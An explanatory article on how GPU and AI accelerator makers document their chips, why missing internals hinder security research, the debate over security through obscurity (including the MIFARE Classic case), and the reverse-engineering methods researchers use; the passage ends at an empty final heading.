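# Undocumented GPU and AI accelerator internals as a barrier to security research

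## What chipmakers publish and what they keep closed

A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the same design suits the matrix multiplications inside AI models. GPUs, mostly from NVIDIA, now do the bulk of AI work. Cloud companies have also designed custom AI chips, called accelerators, for their own data centres. Examples include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium.

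GPU and AI accelerator makers publish instructions for programming their chips but far less about how the chips work inside. This gap affects security researchers because many of the flaws they look for are in parts that programmers can ignore, such as memory controllers and the small control processors that manage the chip. Before researchers can look for flaws in undocumented parts, they have to reverse engineer them, working out the design from the chip's behaviour, code or silicon. People in the field disagree about whether this extra work protects users or mainly keeps flaws hidden.

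### How a GPU runs a program

Suppose a programmer wants an NVIDIA GPU to add two long lists of numbers. The programmer writes the code in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming framework, and marks one function to run on the GPU. Programmers call such a function a kernel. (The core of an operating system is also a kernel, and the two have nothing to do with each other.)

NVIDIA's compiler turns the ordinary part of the code into CPU instructions. The GPU part goes through two stages. First the compiler produces PTX, a documented instruction language for a virtual GPU, which stays compatible across chip generations. Then NVIDIA's tools translate PTX into SASS, the instructions that a particular generation of chips runs. According to *NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026), a paper on analysing GPU binaries, the finished file can contain PTX, SASS for several generations, or both. Some developers leave out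 the PTX to protect their intellectual property or save space.

When the program starts, it hands its work to the driver, the software through which programs and the operating system control the GPU. Part of the driver runs in user mode, inside the program, and part runs in kernel mode, inside the operating system and with its full privileges. The driver gets the two lists into the GPU's memory and puts commands into a command buffer, a queue that the GPU reads.

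The GPU then starts thousands of threads, each of which adds one pair of numbers. The hardware groups threads into warps of 32, and all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data. A large GPU has more than a hundred processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, and each holds many warps at once. Schedulers in each block choose which warp runs next, so one warp can run while another waits for data.

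Threads wait mostly for memory. When a thread needs a number, the hardware first checks a small, fast cache inside the multiprocessor, then a larger cache shared by all the multiprocessors. If neither has it, the request goes to a memory controller, the circuit that manages the GPU's main memory, which is DRAM. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a tiny cell and arranges the cells in rows, with many rows to a bank. To read one number, the controller has to activate a whole row.

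Control processors on a GPU or AI accelerator handle start-up, clock speeds, power and error reports. They run firmware, which manufacturers usually ship as signed binaries without source code. The signature lets the chip reject any firmware that the manufacturer did not approve.

### How it can go wrong

Cloud customers, called tenants, may share a GPU, either at the same time or one after another. If two tenants' programs share a cache, one can learn something about the other's activity by timing its own memory requests. This is a side channel, a leak of information through timing, contention, power use or another by-product of computing. Two programs can also cooperate to create a covert channel, a hidden communication path that isolation should have prevented. One program deliberately causes delays, and the other times them.

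Repeatedly activating the same rows of memory can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until bits there flip, an effect known as Rowhammer. Error-correcting code (ECC) gives some protection. It stores extra bits alongside the data, and the hardware uses them to repair a single flipped bit and detect some larger errors.

Vendors sell isolation as a feature. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one GPU into partitions, and workloads in one partition should not be able to affect or observe those in another. Confidential computing aims to keep a customer's data secret even from the owner of the machine. Anyone checking these claims needs to know what the partitions still share and which part of the chip enforces the boundary.

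A basic tool for studying undocumented hardware is the microbenchmark, a small program that isolates one hardware behaviour, usually by timing it. Researchers who find a flaw normally report it privately to the vendor and publish after an agreed delay, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The flaw may then get an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A product's vulnerability record consists of its CVE entries, its vendor's security bulletins and the research papers on it.

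### What is public, layer by layer

Every vendor documents its programming model better than any other layer, because customers will not buy a chip they cannot program. NVIDIA's PTX manual gives the operands and the exact arithmetic of each instruction. For Trainium, Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), which developers use to write their own kernels. AWS keeps the interface current and dates version 0.7.0 to 19 October (AWS, 2026).

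The instruction set, one level down, is the list of commands that a chip accepts, and vendors differ in what they publish about it. NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities*, the manual for the company's tools for inspecting GPU binaries, lists the SASS instructions of each generation from Turing (2018) onward, with a name and a few words of description for each. Some descriptions are clear, such as "FP32 Add" for FADD, but CCTL is described only as "Cache Control", with no indication of which cache or what sort of control. Six instructions in the Turing list have the same description, "Logic Operation".

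Wan and colleagues needed precise instruction meanings for their analysis tool, but found that the manual does not describe instruction formats, how operands work or side effects. It also omits the number of general-purpose registers, which hold a thread's working values. There are 256, one of which always reads as zero. They took the layout of a Turing instruction from earlier reverse engineering. Each instruction is 128 bits long, including a 24-bit control code that the compiler uses to set how long the hardware stalls and which earlier results it waits for. The PTX manual is some help, but a SASS instruction may behave differently from the PTX instruction of the same name.

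AMD publishes its GPU instruction sets. When it released the guide for its RDNA 3.5 graphics chips, AMD wrote that its instruction-set guides cover the available instructions and their encodings, the program's state, and how the processing core interacts with the memory hierarchy. AMD's *CDNA4 Instruction Set Architecture Reference Guide* (2025) covers a current line of data-centre accelerators. AMD also supplies the specifications as machine-readable files and lists nine architectures that have them, from the first CDNA and RDNA generations to the fourth of each. However, according to Phoronix's *AMD Publishes RDNA 3.5 ISA Documentation*, AMD publishes fewer documents than it once did and puts the effort into its open-source Linux driver, which serves as a living reference.

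Intel has published the most manuals, but none for its newest GPUs. Its *Hardware Specifications* page goes back to the Core processors of 2010, and a typical set has volumes on instructions, data structures and registers. The most recent GPUs in the index of Intel (2022) are the Alchemist and Arctic Sound-M designs. More than half a year after the release of the next generation, Battlemage, a developer with the username foa asked for its manual on Intel's support forum, and Intel staff promised to look into it. Over a year later, a second developer asked for the manual for research purposes, and an Intel employee replied that none was available and there was no date for one.

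The microarchitecture is the internal design that carries out instructions, including caches, schedulers, memory controllers and counters. Vendors describe it in outline but mostly keep the finer workings private. NVIDIA's white papers give a basic overview of changes between generations, and its tuning guides add details about memory that affect speed. AMD keeps an index that includes microarchitecture overviews and documentation of performance counters, the circuits that count events such as cache misses. xpu.pub's *Researchers Reveal GPU Architecture's Warped World*, an analyst's post, contrasts this with CPUs, where documenting a design from outside would seem strange. Its example is a group at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya that had to write SASS by hand to learn how an NVIDIA chip two generations old fetches instructions and caches its registers.

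NVIDIA already has at least some of this material in a form it can share. The developers of Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, list sources on NVIDIA hardware on a page titled *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*. According to one entry, the software company Red Hat has NVIDIA's documentation on instruction latencies (how long each instruction takes) under a non-disclosure agreement. The page advises anyone who lacks a figure to ask one of two developers in a chat channel.

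NVIDIA does not publish how its current GPUs map physical addresses to locations in DRAM, a small part of the microarchitecture that matters a great deal for security. A program's memory address goes through two translations. Page tables, which the driver sets up, turn it into a physical address, and the memory controller then turns the physical address into a particular bank and row of DRAM. Controllers usually scatter neighbouring addresses over many banks so that they can serve several requests in parallel. Programmers can safely ignore the second translation, but Rowhammer researchers need to know it because their test activates the rows next to a chosen row, and without the mapping they cannot tell which addresses are in those rows.

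Control registers are numbered locations on the chip that software writes to to change what the hardware does. NVIDIA has published part of the documentation for this layer. In August 2019 it put a set of hardware documents on GitHub under a permissive licence, in a repository named open-gpu-doc. GamingOnLinux (2019) reported that the repository included material on the BIOS, memory settings and Falcon, a control processor NVIDIA designed. Some of the material was older, because NVIDIA had previously kept the collection on a download server and moved it mainly to make versions easier to track.

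NVIDIA's announcement, which Zeus News' *NVIDIA Starts Publishing GPU Hardware Documentation To Help Open-Source Drivers* reproduces, acknowledged that the release covered only "portions" of the hardware interface and that "not all interfaces have been published". Phoronix's *NVIDIA Publishes 73k Lines Worth Of 3D Header Files* reported a later batch that covers the 3D engines of every generation from Fermi to Ampere. Most of the repository consists of such headers, which name the settings that a driver can change through the command buffer. They don't describe what the hardware does with a command that no sensible driver would send.

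NVIDIA's best-known open-source release does not include its GPU firmware. In 2022 the company began publishing the source code of its kernel-mode Linux driver. In the announcement, NVIDIA said it expected outside review to improve the driver's quality and security, but that the user-mode part would remain closed and the open driver would work with the same firmware as the closed one. The open driver has since become the main one. *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) announced the full move, and according to its 2026 driver notes, NVIDIA supports Blackwell and later GPUs, as well as confidential computing on any GPU, only with the open driver.

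Anyone can now read the NVIDIA driver code that runs inside the operating system. That code depends on firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), a control processor on the chip. According to the instructions in Debian's copy of the source, the two must run together. A pseudonymous commenter on the Linux news site LWN, cypherpunks2 (2025), in *Open Source?*, argued that NVIDIA was able to open the driver because it had first moved the sensitive low-level code into this firmware. A pseudonymous comment is weak evidence of a company's motives, but the technical part of the argument has better support, because NVIDIA itself credited the move to the GSP with making the open code ready for data-centre use.

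The lowest layer is the silicon design, which consists of the circuit descriptions and layouts a factory uses to make the chip. None of these vendors publishes it for its AI accelerators.

### Custom chips and the vendors side by side

Custom AI chips are better documented than their reputation suggests, at least for programmers who want to make their code faster. AWS's guide to Trainium3 gives the sizes of both on-chip memories (32 MiB and 2 MiB), the width of the data paths and the clock speed of the main compute engine (2.4 GHz). Its guide to the first Trainium generation gives the number of engines that move data. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* page describes how a TPU is divided into cores, each with matrix, vector and scalar units, and gives the dimensions of the matrix units (256 by 256 multipliers in recent versions, 128 by 128 in earlier ones). *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*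 (Gupta and Mugazambi, April 2026) describes the newest designs.

The larger difference has been physical access. For years outsiders could only rent these chips through the cloud, so they could not open the case, attach probes or read out the firmware. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Google did not name the buyers and still keeps most of its chips for internal use or rental. By October, Meta was serving AI models on TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Amazon plans to sell Trainium directly from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Sales on this scale go to large companies, and a university laboratory still cannot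 order a single chip the way it orders a graphics card.

The position of the five vendors in December 2026 looks like this:

| Vendor | Main public documents | Closed or missing | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | PTX manual; short list of SASS instructions; part of the hardware interface (on GitHub since 2019); kernel-mode driver source (since 2022) | Full SASS reference; user-mode driver source; firmware source; address mapping | Buy or rent |
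| AMD | Instruction-set guides with encodings, also as machine-readable files; open-source Linux driver | Fewer hardware documents than in earlier years | Buy or rent |
| Intel | Programmer's manuals with instructions and registers, up to Alchemist | Manual for Battlemage, with no date set | Buy |
| Google (TPU) | Architecture pages and articles on the main blocks of the chip | Detail below those main blocks | Rent; first deliveries to customers' sites in 2026 |
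| AWS (Trainium) | Kernel interface; architecture guides with memory sizes and clock speeds | Detail that kernel developers do not need | Rent; direct sales planned from late 2027 |

### What volunteers have filled in

A good part of what is publicly known about NVIDIA hardware comes from people outside the company who wanted a working open-source driver. The oldest large collection is envytools' *nVidia hardware documentation*. It covers the register ranges, the performance counters, the Falcon processor, the memory controllers and the crossbar that connects them to the rest of the chip. This is much closer to what a security researcher needs than anything in a programming guide. But the coverage ends with Maxwell, a generation from 2014, and the memory-controller chapters are named after even older chips.

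Mesa's page of sources for developers of NVK, an open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs, lists official headers, white papers and the PTX manual alongside academic papers and the output of hobby projects. One contributor wrote a program that automatically works out the instruction encodings of the Hopper and Ada generations. Another compiled a list of instructions for recent chips from the error messages of NVIDIA's disassembler, which turns binary code into readable instructions. NVK's developers then run instructions on real hardware to check whether they behave as expected.

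The page also gives a small example of what happens when a vendor publishes. Driver developers used to rely on command names that envytools contributors had reverse-engineered. Nobody updates those any more, because NVK takes the names from NVIDIA's headers. Vendor documentation has not replaced the volunteers' work on instruction encodings and timings, which they have to start again with each new generation.

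### What a security analyst needs instead

Chipmakers write nearly all of these documents for programmers. AMD recommends its instruction-set guide to compiler writers, tool authors and developers who want faster code. NVIDIA released its hardware documents to support open-source driver development. AWS limits its architecture guides to what kernel developers "can directly control". These choices make sense for those readers, but security analysts have other questions that the documents don't answer.

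A developer using Trainium3's 32 MiB buffer needs to know its size, while a security analyst wants to know whether anything erases it between one customer's job and the next. With a cache, the developer cares about capacity and speed, and the analyst about which tenants share it and whether one can push out another's data. A register description good enough for a driver gives the values the driver should write. An analyst also has to know who else can write to the register, what the other values do, and whether the firmware checks them first.

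Documentation written for programmers can also help security researchers. AMD's published instruction encodings are as useful for disassembling a suspicious binary as for speeding up a game, and a list of performance counters helps an analyst check whether one tenant can use them to spy on another. The same manuals are of little use for a Rowhammer test, because programmers don't need to know about DRAM rows to write correct code. AMD documents its instructions much better than NVIDIA does, but that is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could test either company's memory or firmware.

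An analyst can use the open kernel modules to follow a request through the driver until it reaches the GSP. Whether the GPU rejects requests it should reject may depend partly on the firmware, which the analyst has only as a binary.

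## Three positions on closed documentation

In 2004 the American law professor Peter Swire published an article about two contradictory slogans on secrecy. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, because outside review improves a design, while military and intelligence experts say "loose lips sink ships".

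One camp in the debate on chip documentation holds that leaving internals undocumented slows attackers down. Critics answer that it mostly hides flaws, from customers as well as attackers. Others would let only selected reviewers see the internals.

### Secrecy as protection

The best case for closed GPU internals combines arguments from writers on software flaws, a maker of transit cards and Swire, none of whom was discussing GPUs. It is a reconstruction, not the stated policy of NVIDIA or its rivals. When NVIDIA released the source code for its kernel-mode driver in 2022, however, it said it expected outside review to make the driver more secure.

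The simplest argument for closed documentation is that it makes attacks harder. Securosis, a security research firm, wrote that "secrets can be good". It pointed out that attackers differ in skill and that every obstacle makes a successful attack harder, especially if the defender finds and fixes the hole first. On a GPU, the obstacle is reverse engineering. Someone who wants to flip bits in another tenant's memory must first work out how the card arranges its DRAM rows, and many people who could follow published instructions could not do that themselves. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of his theory, Swire (2001) reported from interviews with network security experts that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script, and if a step fails, they don't know why.

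There is some evidence that withholding details slows real attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population, and the risk of a first attack was higher. But a software flaw is much closer to a working attack than a description of a memory controller is. A manual with the layout of the DRAM rows would save an attacker one stage of the work, but it wouldn't show whether the bits flip.

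Another reason to keep chip documentation closed is that hardware flaws are harder to fix than software flaws, which can usually be patched. A GPU maker can change the driver and the firmware, but not the circuits in cards it has already sold. Swire addressed this situation in his draft. If defenders have fixed everything they can and a flaw remains, he wrote, openness helps more attackers learn how to exploit it without leading to any improvement. His example was the history of codes. In some periods the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers wrote, so a government had good reason to hide how its ciphers worked.

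Anyone who thinks that leaks through shared caches are unavoidable in fast hardware can make the same argument about caches. But the argument applies only to flaws that nobody can work around. A cloud company that can't repair a cache can still stop two customers from sharing it, if it knows that it should.

Keeping internals closed also leaves engineers free to redesign them. NVIDIA keeps PTX compatible across generations and changes SASS underneath it. If the company documented SASS in full, some customers would write programs in it and complain when those programs broke on the next chip. This argument is plausible, but AMD publishes its instruction sets and still changes them, which weakens it.

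Companies also keep internals secret to protect themselves from competitors. Swire later separated this motive from security, as Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes. A company with a competitive motive asks whether it will win more business through secrecy, as with a trade secret, or through openness, as when an open standard attracts customers. The details of a scheduler may be worth a lot to NVIDIA as long as AMD and Google don't have them. That is a legitimate reason to keep them secret, but it gives customers no reason to think their data is safer.

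In his 2001 draft, Swire also predicted that companies with monopoly power would hide more about their systems than is good for society. NVIDIA, which dominates AI hardware, publishes less about its instruction set than AMD does about its own. This fits the prediction, but two companies are a very small sample.

### Secrecy as a cover for flaws

Critics of closed designs usually start from a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883 as one of six requirements for military ciphers. Under this rule, the system "must not require secrecy", and it should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*). In its modern form, the principle is that a cryptosystem's security should depend only on the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Claude Shannon stated it more briefly as "the enemy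 knows the system".

Kerckhoffs's requirement that a cipher stay secure even if the enemy knows its design has a practical basis. An army with thousands of cipher machines in the field can't replace their design when the enemy captures one, but a key is short and its users can replace it in a minute. His next requirement was that keys should be easy to change.

Kerckhoffs asked designers to build a system as if the enemy already had its design. A company can do that without publishing the design, but its customers will then find it hard to tell whether it did. In a blog post filed under *Entries Tagged "disclosure"*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier offered a broader version of the rule, "security based on secrecy is inherently fragile", to virologists who were debating whether to publish dangerous research.

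### The MIFARE Classic precedent

The best-known chip to fail in this way was in the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card made by the Dutch company NXP. London used it for Oyster tickets, and many companies used it for office doors. The card and reader use a cipher called Crypto-1 to prove to each other that they know the same key. NXP kept the cipher secret and built it only into hardware, so there was no software to reverse-engineer. Nohl, Evans and colleagues noted in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* that the design had stayed undisclosed for 14 years and across more than a billion units.

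The researchers recovered the cipher from the chip itself. They dissolved the plastic card, then polished through the chip's six layers, photographing each one with an ordinary optical microscope. The chip had several thousand logic gates but only about 70 types of gate. Given one example of a type, their software found all the others, and it searched the whole chip in under ten minutes. They then traced the wiring in the corner that held the cipher and worked out the missing details from the messages between card and reader.

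Crypto-1 was weak. Its keys were only 48 bits long, so specialised hardware could try every one in under an hour. The card's random numbers, which should make each session different, had only 16 bits and depended only on how long the card had been switched on, because the chip reset its random number generator to the same state at every start. The reset was unnecessary and took up extra circuitry. Nohl and colleagues listed several repairs that would have fitted on the same area of silicon. None would have made the cipher suitable for high security, but a reviewer could have suggested them before NXP sold a billion chips.

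*Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) describes how a second group reconstructed the cipher without opening a chip. They built a programmable imitation card for about 40 euros, sent chosen messages to a reader and inferred the design from its replies. A description of a related NXP cipher, already on the internet, helped them guess the structure. Their faster attack recovered a key in less than a second on an ordinary computer, and they carried out their attacks on the real London and Dutch transit systems. They argue that such details always come out eventually, and that keeping them secret until then "only leads to a less well-vetted system that is prone to mistakes".

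NXP defended secrecy in public, so the case also shows the other side of the argument. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008), where the second group worked, said it had immediately told NXP and the Dutch government about the results in confidence. It had withheld further details since March and sent NXP the article in June, four months before it was due to be published. In July NXP asked a court to block publication.

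SecureIDNews' *Dutch researchers publish Mifare hack* reported NXP's argument that publication would irresponsibly expose the card to hacking and harm public transport and other systems. It also reported the researchers' reply that clones of the chip had been available since 2004, so somebody outside NXP had understood it for at least that long. SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008) reported that the court sided with the university and held that freedom of speech outweighed NXP's commercial interests.

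The clones prove that someone knew the cipher, but not that criminals knew its weaknesses. A columnist in The Guardian (2008) thought that criminals either knew already or soon would. The columnist also argued that NXP's security was so bad because customers did not know how to evaluate it, and either asked the wrong questions or believed the marketing answers.

The story also partly supports the case for secrecy. Nohl (2008) conceded in a conference talk that obscurity adds security in the short run, although the lack of peer review hurts later. For a product that customers replace every few years, the short run may be most of its life. Once the details were out, NXP could not patch the roughly 200 million cards in use. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008) quotes an NXP manager who could only offer to help customers migrate to a newer card.

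The microscope half of the precedent is a weak guide to GPUs. Nohl and colleagues worked on about one square millimetre of silicon, while modern chips can have billions of transistors. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering in *SoK*. They describe preparation and imaging equipment that costs millions of dollars, and they found a widening gap between the chips that academics study and current manufacturing technology. A university group is unlikely to work out the design of a current data-centre GPU from microscope images. The 40-euro imitation card is a better comparison, because GPU researchers also send inputs to a closed device and infer its design from what comes back.

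### A cipher rule for hardware without keys

Some parts of a GPU do have keys. The manufacturer signs firmware with one, and confidential computing also depends on them. Kerckhoffs's principle applies literally to these parts, so someone who knows the complete design of the signature check should still be unable to load forged firmware.

Taken strictly, Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't apply to a shared cache, because a cache has no key. If one tenant can learn about another by timing the cache, the manufacturer has no secret value it could change to restore the isolation. Petitcolas gives a wider reading, in which any secret in a security system is a potential point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

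An address mapping does badly on that test. If every card of a model uses the same mapping, anyone who works it out on one card knows it for all of them, and the manufacturer can't replace it the way a user changes a password.

Critics can argue that if the isolation between tenants depends on nobody knowing the mapping, the manufacturer is relying on a poor secret, and if it doesn't, publishing the mapping would do little harm.

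The dilemma leaves out partial protection. ECC corrects some flipped bits but not others, and an attacker who can target bits precisely may do better than one who can't. Chip designers also have fewer alternatives than cryptographers, who can replace a weak cipher with a strong one. NXP already sold cards with a better, publicly reviewed cipher at a higher price, but a GPU designer has no standard leak-free cache that is as fast as the leaky one. The principle is therefore good advice about what a designer should rely on, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the manufacturer should publish the documentation.

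### Access for some

Selective access seems to let experts find flaws before the chips ship without revealing the internals to attackers. A single reviewer with a copy of Crypto-1 might well have noticed the 16-bit random numbers. Manufacturers already share some internals in confidence, as NVIDIA did with Red Hat, although that was for driver work and not for security. Access could range from one audit contract to a standing programme for universities. Evidence that attacks spread more slowly after limited disclosure of software flaws also supports selective access.

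The weakness is that everyone else has to trust the reviewers. Karadağ and colleagues describe this problem in hardware reverse engineering, which is used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain work. A government agency that hires a contractor can't verify the results independently because the tools and data are proprietary. Karadağ and colleagues warn that leaving the capability with "a few cleared actors" erodes independent verification.

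Karadağ and colleagues also found that authors released their tools or data for 10% of papers with defence funding or affiliation and 7% of those with industry affiliation, compared with 19% of the rest. Confidentiality is a likely reason for the difference but may not be the only one. Reproducibility is also poor in the open part of the field, as Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers.

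If the manufacturer chooses the reviewers, a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and the confidentiality terms may let the manufacturer decide whether customers learn of a bad result. NXP went to court to stop independent academics from publishing after they had given it months of notice. Reviewers who had signed away the right to publish would presumably have found it harder to defend themselves.

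The size of the group also affects whether it can keep a secret. Swire imagined a software company that tells only its authorised service representatives about a flaw. That would be at least thousands of people, and he doubted that the company could keep the news from hackers. He concluded that security clearances, which armies use to protect secrets, are generally unsuitable for civilian computer security. A dozen auditors could probably keep a secret, but they could examine much less of the chip than several hundred researchers.

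### Swire's model, applied to a GPU

Swire illustrated his own answer with a pit covered in leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but if he survives and tells his friends, they will all walk around it. The owner then needs a high wall, which works even against people who can see it.

In Swire's model, the value of hiding a defence depends on how well it works against an attacker who has not encountered it before, how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they share what they learn. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) noted that the model uses only "high" and "low" rankings, not numbers.

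A graphics card's undocumented DRAM mapping works well at first as a defence against attackers who have never studied the card, but there are several reasons not to rely on it. Anyone can buy the card and test it at home for as long as they like, unobserved and with little to lose if an attempt fails. Every microbenchmark returns a measurement, so attackers learn from failures too. Those who succeed can post their results online, as driver developers have done for years with instruction encodings.

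The conclusion is different for custom AI chips. In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a message to a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) quoted his exchange with Swire. Aitel had objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't always true, for instance when the software runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access.

While TPUs and Trainium chips were available only through the cloud, outsiders could run timing tests on them, but had to pay for the time and use machines that the cloud company could monitor. Secrecy is more valuable under those conditions than after the chips go on sale.

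In Swire's model, defenders can also turn a repeated attack back into a first one by changing the defence. Each new GPU generation partly has this effect, because volunteers have to work out its encodings and timings again. Within a generation, the hardware that people have already mapped stays the same.

Swire suggested that software companies might ship thousands of slightly different versions of a program, so that what an attacker learns from one copy doesn't work on the next. A GPU could do something similar by choosing its memory mapping at random each time it starts. The random value would be a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, and the manufacturer could publish the rest of the design. An attacker might still be able to measure the new mapping after every restart, so the idea would need testing.

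Swire made an exception for surveillance because a burglar can walk past a hidden camera without discovering it, whereas he discovers a pit by falling into it. A cloud company's rules for flagging suspicious memory activity are like the camera, so the company has a good reason to keep them secret even if the manufacturer has a poor one for hiding the memory layout.

In the 2004 article Swire added the defenders' side. He sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and gave each combination a name:

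| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

GPU internals probably belong under information sharing, the category where selective access is most attractive. A memory map would save work for attackers, but also for researchers testing the card and cloud companies trying to learn what their tenants share. Only the manufacturer can redesign the chip, but its customers can turn on ECC or stop sharing GPUs between tenants.

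Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many outside users, no way to inform only the friendly ones and no chain of command to put fixes in place. These conditions fit the owners of gaming cards and university clusters quite well, but they fit the big cloud companies poorly, since there are few of them and NVIDIA can contact them privately.

### Where the positions part

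Much of this disagreement is about facts, including how much work the missing documentation adds for researchers. If a competent team can reconstruct what it needs in a few weeks, secrecy does little to protect the hardware from attackers or to hide its flaws. It does more of both if the work takes years or requires equipment that only states can afford.

How researchers came to understand real flaws is also relevant. Critics predict that researchers will miss or underestimate a flaw until someone works out an undocumented detail, and will then judge it much more serious. Defenders of secrecy could accept this and still argue that the delay was worthwhile, provided attackers also lacked the detail.

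Closed documentation may prevent outsiders from verifying features that manufacturers sell as security, such as confidential computing. Testing a closed device can show that an attack works, but repeated failed attacks are weaker evidence that the design is sound. Supporters of selective access think a few trusted reviewers can check the design instead. How much customers should rely on those reviews depends on what the reviewers are allowed to see and publish.

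A chip may have few published flaws because it is well designed or because few people have been able to examine it. Readers can't tell which from the number of flaws unless they also know how many people looked for them and what access they had.

The hardest question to settle is whether secrecy slows attackers or defenders more, which the security engineer Ross Anderson modeled mathematically. Both groups lack the same documentation, but they have different budgets and work under different rules. Karadağ and colleagues write that legal restrictions "often bind only law-abiding researchers, while adversaries ignore them". But a poorly funded criminal may give up where a university team with a grant keeps going.

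## What missing documentation costs a researcher

Researchers outside NVIDIA have worked out much of how its GPUs operate internally. Their papers describe the methods in detail but include little about how long the work took. Most teams combine several methods because each misses details that another can reveal.

### Timing a few instructions

In a timing microbenchmark, a researcher reads the GPU's clock, runs a few instructions, reads the clock again and checks whether the elapsed time fits a guess about the design. Huerta and Cruz (2025) used this method in *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* to find out how Ampere GPUs store their registers. Their four-person Catalan group had to write SASS by hand because NVIDIA offers no tool for writing it.

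One of their test programs multiplies and adds values from several registers. It took five clock cycles when the last two registers were both odd-numbered, six when one was odd and one even, and seven when both were even. All the other registers it read were even-numbered, so the pattern fits a design with two banks, one for odd-numbered registers and one for even, where reads from the same bank have to queue.

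Timing measurements are better for ruling designs out than for proving one right, because two different designs can take the same number of cycles. Huerta and Cruz found no model of register reads that fitted all their experiments, so they chose one that fitted nearly all. They also couldn't confirm how the GPU prefetches instructions, so they assumed a simple buffer with 16 entries, the size that made their simulator most accurate. That assumption is reasonable for a simulator, but it would be a poor basis for telling a customer that nothing leaks through the buffer.

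Timings from the GPU's clock can also be misleading, because the clock counts cycles and the length of a cycle changes with the chip's speed. *Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an RTX 3080, which runs at 210 to 2,100 MHz. At top speed, fetching data from the shared L2 cache takes about 530 cycles. At around 550 MHz, a request that misses the L2 cache and goes on to main memory takes about the same number. A researcher who measures 530 cycles can't tell which happened without knowing the chip's speed.

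### An instruction with an undocumented effect

Zhang and colleagues avoided the clock by using discard, an instruction NVIDIA introduced with Ampere. According to the PTX manual, discard removes a 128-byte block from the L2 cache without saving any changes to memory.

To find out what else it does, they ran an experiment on two multiprocessors, X and Y. Each loaded the same block, which contained 0, into its own small L1 cache. X then wrote 1 to the block and Y wrote 2. The hardware does not keep the L1 caches consistent with each other, so each kept its own version. X discarded the block, and both read it again. Y still got 2, but X got 0, the original value from memory.

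X's result showed that discard had also removed the block from X's own L1 cache, an effect the manual omits. Y's result showed that a block can disappear from L2 but stay in another multiprocessor's L1. Further experiments of this kind showed when the caches pass changes down to the next level, and that the GPU empties the L1 caches each time it switches between programs.

The researchers needed these details before they could build their attack. It estimates, without timing anything, how heavily another program has used part of the L2 cache. They used it to identify the websites a user visited and to recover keystrokes from an on-screen keyboard. NVIDIA acknowledged the work.

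An instruction like this gives clearer results than timing with a clock, but only for the parts of the chip it affects. Researchers also depend on NVIDIA having included one, and GPUs before Ampere have no comparable instruction.

### Making requests collide

Researchers can also find out what two programs share by making them compete for it. In *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with the L2 cache of the H20, a data-centre GPU. The cache consists of slices that work in parallel, so updates to different slices hardly delay each other, but if two updates go to the same slice, one has to wait.

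Wang and colleagues took 1,024 addresses, tested every ordered pair and counted 12,288 slow ones. If the hardware spreads addresses evenly over S slices, one pair in S should collide, so

S = 1,024² / 12,288 = 85.33.

A chip can't have a third of a slice. They concluded that the hardware first sorts addresses into 128 groups and then fits the groups into 96 real slices. On this account 64 slices take one group each and 32 slices take two. The chance of a collision is then

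64 × (1/128)² + 32 × (2/128)² = 3/256,

or one in 85.33, which matches the measurement exactly.

Collisions are good evidence that two addresses or tenants share something, but weaker evidence of what they share. The method also needs enough traffic to cause a delay. Wang and colleagues could not use it to find out which slices belong together because their test programs could not saturate a memory-side controller, each of which handles more than 300 GiB per second. They had to compare small differences in delay, measured from 42 multiprocessors, and look for slices with similar patterns.

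Wang and colleagues could recover only part of the rule that assigns addresses to slices. The hardware applies the rule to physical addresses, but an ordinary program sees only virtual ones. The two agree in their last 21 bits when the GPU uses 2 MB pages, so the team published the rule for those bits.

### Reading binaries and driver code

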